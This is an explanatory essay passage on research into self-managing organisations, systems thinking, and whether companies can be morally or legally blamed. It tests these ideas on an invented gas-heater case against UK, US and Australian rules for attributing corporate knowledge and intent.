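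Lee and Edmondson did not find that self-management makes companies more or less successful. They noted that there is little evidence on the results of similar forms of organisation, that most of the research consists of case studies, and that the effects of an organisation's design are notoriously hard to establish. They also reported that people differ in how attracted they are to such workplaces and how comfortable they feel in them. A company that abolishes its managers may therefore also change who works there.

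That happened at Zappos, where Hsieh offered severance pay in 2015 to employees who did not want to work under the new system. By early the next year about 18 per cent of the staff had left, though some probably left for the money or for other reasons. Comparing the company's results before and after the change therefore means comparing different members as well as different forms. The departure of unhappy employees could have improved results, or the loss of experienced ones could have worsened them. Valve's success is just as hard to attribute to its form, because the company also owns Steam, a hugely profitable online shop for other companies' games.

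One case would show little even without these complications. Suppose half of all new companies would survive for five years as hierarchies, and 60 per cent would survive if they were self-managing. Four in ten self-managing companies would still fail, even though the form had helped. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 400 companies of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because journalists and business schools prefer dramatic successes and failures.

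Lee and Edmondson suggest comparing companies that adopt Holacracy with similar hierarchical ones, which may be feasible now that hundreds of organisations have adopted it. Companies matched by size and industry could still employ different kinds of people, so researchers would also need to follow employees who moved between the two groups. The studies that Moghani lists as using this movers method cover subjects such as health care, voting and carbon emissions, but not self-management.

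Lee and Edmondson also propose field experiments in which researchers introduce self-management in some parts of a company and not in others. These would deal better with the problem of who joins, but they would not test a self-managing organisation. By their definition, a self-managing department inside a hierarchy does not count as one, because senior managers can still take its authority away.

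Research on teams suggests that the effect of the form depends on the members. Smith School of Business' *The Trouble With Self-Managing Teams* describes a study comparing self-managing teams with traditionally led ones. Differences in how members approached their goals could undermine the self-managing teams. A company with this problem might reasonably blame either the form or the members, since the two don't suit each other.

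Members can also fail to use the authority that a form gives them. Schoenberger reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Michael Lee's 2024 study of decentralised authority examines how people learn to "work from roles" instead of "work from rank". Lee's next project concerns a decentralised organisation that had to impose more hierarchy to survive the COVID-19 pandemic. Some workers saw this as a betrayal. Such a case helps separate the effect of form from the effect of members, because the form changes while many of the members stay the same, but the pandemic changed their circumstances too.

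### When structure does produce the behaviour

Systems thinkers would object that this caution about blaming the form can lead back to blaming individuals. The American management consultant W. Edwards Deming warned against this with a demonstration. Volunteers play workers whose job is to produce white beads. They dip a paddle with fifty holes into a box in which a fifth of the beads are red, and each red bead counts as a defect. A foreman praises the volunteers who draw few red beads and threatens those who draw many, although none of them can control the result. The average is about ten red beads, and in a group of six, luck alone typically separates the best from the worst by about seven.

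In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming estimated, from experience rather than measurement, that 94 per cent of problems and opportunities for improvement belong to the system, which is management's responsibility. His bead experiment was designed so that workers' skill could not affect the results, whereas surgeons' records in Pennsylvania suggest that surgeons do differ in skill. But a manager who has not checked how much results vary by luck cannot know whether the worst performer on a list is really worse than the others.

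John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has stronger evidence, from a game in which four players supply beer as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, with delays between ordering and delivery. Customer demand rises only once, from four cases a week to eight. Players typically run short, order far too much and end up with huge stocks. In Sterman's 1989 results, teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a good ordering rule. Many players afterwards blamed wild swings in customer demand that had never happened.

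New players keep producing the same pattern, so the personality of any one player is a poor explanation for it. An observer can predict the shortages and the glut from the design stance, using only the delays and what each player can see. But the structure is not the only cause, since players would do much better if they allowed for the beer they had already ordered. The pattern comes from the structure combined with people's ordinary habits, and a company could improve its results by changing either.

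Blaming people can also produce what looks like evidence that they were at fault. Sterman and Nelson Repenning described how managers who think that workers are lazy put more pressure on them. The workers respond by skipping maintenance and training, so output rises for a while, and the managers conclude that the workers had been lazy. When the neglected machines begin to break down, the managers blame laziness again and add more pressure.

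The systems thinkers' claim is compatible with the finding that people mattered more than firms in French pay. The movers method measures how much existing organisations differ in their effects, not how much a new form could change results. If every home-care agency in a country used the same faulty rota, nurses would miss visits wherever they worked, and a study of nurses who changed agency would find no effect of the rota. To discover the fault, somebody would have to change the rota in a few agencies and count the missed visits.

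## Can a firm be blamed, and how does the law decide what it intended?

Suppose a home-care agency's rota sends a nurse to two patients at once, and one of them dies for want of insulin. The relatives may discover that everyone at the agency followed the rules, and they may then want to blame the agency itself. Whether they can do so fairly depends on more than how well the intentional stance predicts what the agency will do. Three claims need separating:

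- Observers can predict the agency's behaviour by ascribing goals to it.
- The agency is morally responsible for what it does.
- The agency has experiences or interests that matter for their own sake.

The claim about prediction doesn't establish either of the others. An opponent can predict a chess computer's moves from its goal of checkmate, but nobody thinks the machine does wrong by taking a queen or minds losing one. An owner can predict what a dog will do from what it wants, and the dog's pain matters morally, but it isn't to blame for eating the family's dinner. So an agent can have both goals and feelings without being responsible for what it does. It is harder to say whether something could be responsible without having feelings, as a firm may be.

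French argued from a corporation's decision structure that it is a moral person. Ouyang and Shiner (1995), in *Organizations and Agency*, point out that he relied on a thin notion of agency, taken from the philosopher Donald Davidson, on which someone is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description. If Jo empties a cup of your coffee, thinking it is cold tea, she is the agent of pouring away your coffee because she meant to pour away whatever was in the cup. That doesn't settle how much blame she deserves. A corporation may well be an agent in this sense, but French needed more to show that it is a moral person.

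Patricia Werhane made a similar point in 1985 with Robotron, an imaginary company run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron has the decision structure French described and is an intentional system, but Werhane denied that it was a moral agent. Ouyang and Shiner think the example doesn't refute French, because he had a weaker kind of intention in mind. It does count against inferring responsibility from predictable goals alone.

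### Three departments and a gas heater

An invented case will help to test the rival views. A company makes portable gas heaters, and three of its departments each know one fact:

- Purchasing knows that the supplier switched in March to a cheaper valve seal, which softens above 80°C. The specification that the buyers check says nothing about temperature.
- Testing knows that the valve reaches 90°C when the heater has run on full for five hours. Its engineers passed the design because the old seal was safe up to 150°C.
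- Customer service knows that many customers leave the heater on full all night. The staff log these calls as questions about running costs.

Anyone who knew all three facts could work out that the heaters may leak gas while people sleep. Nobody at the company knows more than one of them, and no procedure requires the departments to share what they know. In November a heater leaks and two people die.

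### Pettit's case for blaming the company

In a 2007 article, *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit argued that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions: it faces options that differ morally, it can understand what is at stake and has access to the relevant evidence, and it controls which option it takes. Pettit thinks a well-organised company can meet all three.

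The heater company faced a choice of the right kind, since it could have stopped selling the heaters or kept selling them. It also had access to the evidence, although it never put it together. Pettit's condition concerns what an agent can judge, so the company can meet it without knowing the heaters were dangerous, just as a driver who never looks in the mirror can be responsible for hitting a cyclist.

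Control is harder to attribute to a company, because its employees make every decision and pack every box. If they control what happens, there may be nothing left for the company to control. Pettit replies with the example of water boiling in a closed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule strikes the glass at its weak point, but the boiling explains why some molecule was bound to do so. Similarly, a particular packer ships the faulty heater, but if that packer had been ill, the company's arrangements would have ensured that somebody else shipped it. Both the company and the packer can therefore control the outcome, at different levels.

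This shows that the arrangements matter, but a critic can accept that without accepting that the group is an agent. Boiling water controls what happens to the flask in the same sense, and we don't blame the water for it. Pettit therefore also needs the condition about judgement, which raises the disputed question of whether a company makes judgements of its own.

Pettit argues for blaming companies as well as their members mainly because blaming only the members may assign too little blame. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have shut the doors was asleep, the officer responsible for checking them had gone to another post, and the captain had no warning light to show that they were open. The official inquiry described the company as infected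 from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness". But a manslaughter prosecution collapsed in 1990, and neither the company nor anyone who worked for it was convicted.

Members can each have a partial excuse in such a case. One did not know something and could not reasonably have been expected to, another was under pressure, and a third made little difference. The buyers, engineers and call handlers at the heater company all have the first excuse. The total blame they deserve may seem far too small for two deaths. Pettit adds that if companies could never be responsible, people who wanted to do harm would have a reason to organise themselves so that no individual was much to blame. He also thinks that blaming a company can help to make it responsible, much as parents treat a teenager as responsible partly so that the teenager will become responsible.

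The argument from the shortfall is weaker than the argument from incentives. Two deaths in an earthquake are as bad as two deaths from a leaking heater, yet nobody is to blame for the earthquake, so the size of a harm can't show that someone must be to blame for it. The incentive to organise irresponsibly exists whether or not companies have minds. But it supports penalising companies, which one can favour on practical grounds without thinking that the company itself has done wrong.

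Looking further may also show that a member is to blame after all. Suppose the three departments used to meet every month to compare what they knew, and the managing director abolished the meeting because it had delayed four products. The managing director did not know about the seal, but did know what the meeting was for, and so bears much of the blame that seemed to fall on no one. The shortfall that Pettit describes remains only if nobody made such a decision, or if whoever made it had good reason to think it harmless.

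### Velasquez's reply

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez argues that individual members are always causally responsible for a corporate act, and that any intention we ascribe to a corporation is only an "as-if" intention.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, explains the distinction behind the second thesis. For Velasquez, people have intrinsic intentionality because each has a conscious mind that literally contains beliefs and purposes. A collection of people has no intrinsic intentionality. We may still speak as if it did, either descriptively, because it behaves rather like a person, or prescriptively, by declaring that others must treat it as though it had intentions. Legal systems often use the prescriptive form.

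The thesis about causes is hard to deny in the case of the heaters. The leak required a buyer to accept the seal, an engineer to pass the design and a packer to ship the box, and everything the company did was done by someone. But a person can cause a death without being to blame for it. Velasquez's thesis implies that any culprit must be one of these people, but in the version where no meeting was abolished, we may not find one. We would then have to treat the deaths as a misfortune that better arrangements would have prevented.

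That is not absurd, but many people will find it hard to accept because the company, unlike an earthquake, could have responded to a warning. If a customer had written in about a smell of gas, somebody would have opened the letter, and the company might have recalled the heaters. Pettit attributes this responsiveness to the company itself. Velasquez can say that it belongs to the people who open letters and order recalls, and that the three departments had no letter to open. Both views explain the same events, so the case cannot settle which is right. It does show a drawback of each, since Pettit must blame something over and above the members and Velasquez must sometimes blame nobody.

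These positions may be closer in practice than they sound. Someone who agrees with Velasquez can still want the law to fine the company as if it were responsible, because this gives managers a reason to share information. The remaining disagreement is about whether the company deserves the fine. That matters to the people who will pay it: shareholders, and perhaps staff and customers, most of whom did not know about the seal.

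### Responsibility without experience

Velasquez holds that intention requires consciousness, so a company without a conscious mind has no real intentions and cannot be a moral agent. But Christian List, who wrote *Group Agency* with Pettit, defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. None of these requires conscious experience. Fourie reports that List therefore accepts that suitably organised collectives can be moral agents without collective consciousness. Raimo Tuomela and a co-author likewise hold that we can regard some groups as morally responsible even though they lack their members' conscious experience.

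In a 2018 article, *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?*, List tentatively argued that group agents have no conscious experience. The argument draws on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how much information a system's parts produce together beyond what they would produce separately. A company's members, who communicate through emails and meetings, are much less closely connected than the parts of a human brain, so the company is much less integrated than each of its members' brains. The theory attributes consciousness only to systems where integration reaches a peak, and in a company those are the individual people.

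The conclusion depends on the theory being right, and many neuroscientists reject it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by contrast, has argued that if consciousness is entirely a matter of physical organisation, the United States is probably conscious. Still, someone who has never heard of integrated information could reasonably think that a heater company feels nothing, and List's argument is one way to defend that view.

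If List is right, a company can have duties without having a claim to protection for its own sake. If a court considered dissolving the heater company, the reason for caution would be the loss to its employees, owners and customers, not to the company itself. Some rights for companies may still be justified, such as a right to own property or to a fair trial, but only by what those rights do for people. On this view, the participants who ascribed feelings to a considerate grocer would have been wrong to think it more deserving of protection for its own sake.

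List has also compared group agents with AI systems, on the ground that both are agents but not individual humans. Fourie, who makes the same comparison, classes the legal agency of corporations as conventional, their moral agency as contested, and both legal and moral agency in AI systems as controversial.

### Rules that look for one person

Courts have to decide cases even though philosophers disagree. Many offences require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intention, so a court trying a company needs a rule for deciding what the company knew or intended. In the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), Justice James Edelman described a corporation as a construct with no natural existence, and said that "the company intended" usually means that some person's intention counts as the company's under legal rules,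 which are called rules of attribution. To compare these rules, suppose that it is a crime to sell an appliance knowing that it is dangerous, and that prosecutors charge the heater company.

For most of the past century, English courts looked for the company's "directing mind and will". The leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass*, reached the House of Lords in 1971. A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but an assistant put out full-price packets and the manager did not notice. Tesco had a defence if it had taken reasonable care and the fault lay with "another person". The judges decided that the manager of one shop among hundreds was another person. Only the board and the senior officers it had given real control could act *as* the company, rather than for it.

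Under this rule the heater company is not guilty, since its directors knew none of the three facts. It would probably also escape conviction if the head of testing had known all three and not told the board. The rule places intention in a few members at the top, so it favours large companies, where those members are furthest from the work. The owner of a five-person workshop who buys the seals and tests the valves has no such protection. The law firm Ashurst notes in *UK Government Proposes to Extend Corporate Criminal Liability to All Crimes* that the courts' narrow reading made large companies extremely difficult to convict. The *Herald* prosecution failed because prosecutors could not prove manslaughter against anyone senior enough to count as the company. Since 2008 Britain has had a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how badly senior managers organised the company's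 activities. The two deaths from the heater might well lead to that charge, but it would not help prosecute a crime that requires knowledge.

In *Meridian*, a 1995 appeal from New Zealand, Lord Hoffmann took a more flexible approach, asking whose knowledge the makers of this particular law meant to count as the company's. Two investment managers at Meridian had secretly used its funds to buy a large stake in a listed company. The law required Meridian to disclose the stake once it knew about it, but its board did not know. Hoffmann held that the knowledge of the manager who bought the shares was enough. The law was meant to reveal quickly who was buying, and counting only the board's knowledge would have given companies a reason to have boards that paid no attention.

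A court following *Meridian* might decide that a law on dangerous appliances is aimed at whoever checks that they are safe. If the head of testing had known everything, the company would then probably be guilty. The intention still belongs to a member of the company, but the court chooses which member based on the law's purpose. When no member knows enough, the court has nobody to choose, and the company still escapes conviction. Companies also can't easily tell in advance whose knowledge a court will choose.

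Britain has since passed laws that make companies liable for crimes by a wider range of managers. As HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains, a company has been liable since 26 December 2023 for economic crimes, such as fraud, that a senior manager commits, even if that manager is not its directing mind. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced the 2023 provisions and extended this liability to all criminal offences from 29 June 2026, according to Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The senior manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of his or her authority.

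A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant part in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manages them. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* emphasises that the test depends on what people do, not their job title. The head of testing could qualify at a company that makes only heaters but might not at a conglomerate. There are few examples to work from, because when Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) appeared in February, no publicised case had yet used the 2023 rule. SMB's *Taxi for “directing mind and will”! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026) warns that the new test is less straightforward than it looks.

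Section 250 is broad, but it does not cover cases where knowledge is split between employees. A senior manager has to commit the offence, and nobody at the heater company has the knowledge that the offence requires. The rule can also make companies liable when they seem to deserve it less. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. Suppose a rival heater maker did require its departments to share their findings, and its head of safety forged the results to win a bonus. That company could be guilty, even though the first company, which had no such requirement, would not be. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a company can even be liable when it is itself the victim of its senior manager's crime.

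### Adding up what employees know

American federal courts usually hold a company liable for a crime that any employee, whatever their rank, commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule still requires one guilty employee. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved a way to hold a company liable without one.

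The customer in the case, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the same branch 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* recounts that each time he cashed two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what all its employees knew, so the prosecution did not need to show that any one employee knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them. The bank objected that this would make it a criminal for poor internal communication. The appeals court answered that corporations divide up knowledge just as they divide up work, and that a corporation's knowledge is the sum of those parts.

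This is the only one of the rules made for a case like the heaters. Under it, the company knew about the seal, the valve and the customers because purchasing, testing and customer service together held all three facts, so it is probably guilty. Its guilt is not certain because nobody had concluded from those facts that the heater was dangerous, and the jury has to combine them after the deaths.

The doctrine resembles the second step of Dennett's procedure, in which an observer ascribes to a thing the beliefs it ought to have, given what its experience has made available. But Dennett's observer then checks the ascription against behaviour. We would expect a company that knew its heaters leaked at night to recall them, or at least to hide the problem. This company carried on as before, and answered customers' questions about overnight running costs without mentioning gas. An observer who ascribed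 the combined knowledge to the company would have predicted its behaviour less accurately than one who ascribed knowledge only to the separate departments. The knowledge seems to belong more to the jury's model of the company than to the company itself, and treating it as something the company had in October is a form of reification.

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, is among the critics of current doctrine. One complaint is that it reaches companies that were merely negligent in handling information. Negligence is a fault, but a law against *knowingly* selling dangerous goods describes a different one. Courts may share this concern. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* finds that most courts that have considered the doctrine have adopted it but use it sparingly, and Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026)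 reports that it appears only sporadically in the case law.

The offence in the bank's case also required wilfulness. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, the court accepted either collective knowledge or "flagrant organizational indifference" as proof of wilfulness. Indifference is the more convincing ground because it concerns how the bank's staff actually dealt with the duty to report at the time. At the heater company, evidence of indifference might be a pile of unread letters about the smell of gas.

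### Reading intention from a system

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes that courts look for a company's intentions in its working practices, a model she calls Systems Intentionality. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, illustrates it with a cook who follows a cake recipe. We can tell that the cook means to bake a cake without reading anyone's mind. This is true even if a machine beats the eggs, or a helper folds in the flour while daydreaming or out of spite. If the result is pancakes, the cook may say that something went wrong, and may be able to prove it with a broken food processor. But if the same recipe produces pancakes every week and the cook never changes it, we should conclude that the cook means to make pancakes.

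A company's recipe includes its procedures, bonus schemes, default settings and ways of handling complaints, as people use them in practice and not just as the manual describes them. Bant argues that a company must be treated as knowing the features its system needs to work, and that the company has the burden of showing that a result was a mistake.

This reasoning resembles the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and it could make the same mistake of treating every regular result as an aim. *Productivity Partners* shows how evidence can prevent this. Captain Cook College sold online diplomas costing up to 20,000 Australian dollars. The government paid the fees, and students still enrolled after a certain date owed the money plus a 20 per cent charge. More than 90 per cent of students came through agents, who earned a 20 per cent commission when a student passed that date.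 Agents therefore had a financial incentive to sign up even people who did not understand the debt or could not use a computer.

The college had two safeguards. Its staff telephoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent would not be there, and they withdrew students who never took part and could not be reached. About half of the students recruited by agents were leaving before they owed anything, largely because of the second safeguard. After enrolments fell and agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult", the college changed it on 7 September 2015. The agent who had recruited the student now started the call and was present for it, and the college stopped withdrawing inactive students. In August, a manager had warned the chief executive to keep both safeguards. The college had also seen an audit of a partner without these safeguards, where about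 85 per cent of the students who incurred a debt had never opened the course.

The college argued that it had not intended agents to misbehave. Edelman distinguished wanting something from choosing it as a means. A fugitive who boards a plane to Manchester intends to go there, even if it is the last place he or she wants to be. The college's plan to raise profits worked by keeping unsuitable students enrolled, so it intended their enrolment, and the regulator did not have to prove that any individual had chosen this. Justice Michelle Gordon reached the same result, writing that corporations "think" and act through systems. The High Court of Australia dismissed the college's appeal in August 2024, holding that its conduct was unconscionable under consumer law.

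The two judges' reasons match different answers to the philosophers' question. Gordon adopted Bant's view that a system both reveals and embodies a company's intention, which means that a real intention exists in the way the company is organised. Edelman applied the concept of intention to the system "as though" it were a natural person. Velasquez could accept Edelman's approach as a prescriptive as-if.

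The heater company is a harder case than the college, even in the version where the managing director abolished the monthly meeting, because it makes no money from leaking heaters as the college did from unsuitable students. It meant to launch products faster, and the leaks were a side effect that its plan did not need, so by Edelman's test it did not intend them. Nor does Bant's presumption clearly show that it knew of them, because launching without a meeting works well when there is nothing wrong with the seals. The practice does show that the company was willing to take risks it had not examined. An Australian judge reached a comparable conclusion in 2018 about Empower, another training provider. The regulator did not allege that any officer knew of a particular agent's misconduct, but the judge found that the enrolment system reflected "callous indifference" to consumers.

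The answer could change over time. If the company receives its fifth report of a leak in January and its departments still have no way to share information, then leaks have become part of how the company does business, much as pancakes became part of how the cook does business.

Bant and Edelman also differ over which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant fears this would bring back the search for a guilty individual and let companies plead that their executives had noticed nothing. If the monthly meeting had lapsed because managers stopped turning up, Edelman's version might not apply, whereas Bant would treat the lapse as the company's practice. Bant's broader version covers more of what companies do, but it puts a heavier burden on them, since a company may have to explain a habit that nobody decided on. That burden may be tolerable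 in a consumer case but is harder to justify in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove the defendant's state of mind.

The rules give the most different results when who knew what changes slightly. In the middle column below, the head of testing knew all three facts and approved the heaters for sale, and in the last column the managing director did both.

| Rule | Knowledge split | Head of testing knew | Managing director knew |
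|---|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Purpose of the law (*Meridian*) | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Senior manager (UK) | Not guilty | Guilty if the role is important enough | Guilty |
| Collective knowledge | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Systems | Depends on its practices | Depends on its practices | Depends on its practices |

A company could avoid liability under the first three rules by making sure that nobody senior ever learned enough to be guilty. That would not work under collective knowledge, and under the systems approach the arrangement would itself be evidence. But the systems approach is little help with a single decision that departs from everything the company usually does, or with a company too chaotic to have a settled practice. The Volkswagen supervisors' plan would be easier to prove from what they said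 and did than from how the company generally worked.

The people who run a company can be held liable along with it. In *Productivity Partners* the court also found Blake Wills liable. He was chief operating officer of the college's parent company, had sat in the meetings about the audit, and took part in the changes. Wills argued that he had not known the college was acting against good conscience. The judges replied that he needed to know only the facts that made its conduct against good conscience, even if he did not know a court would call it that.
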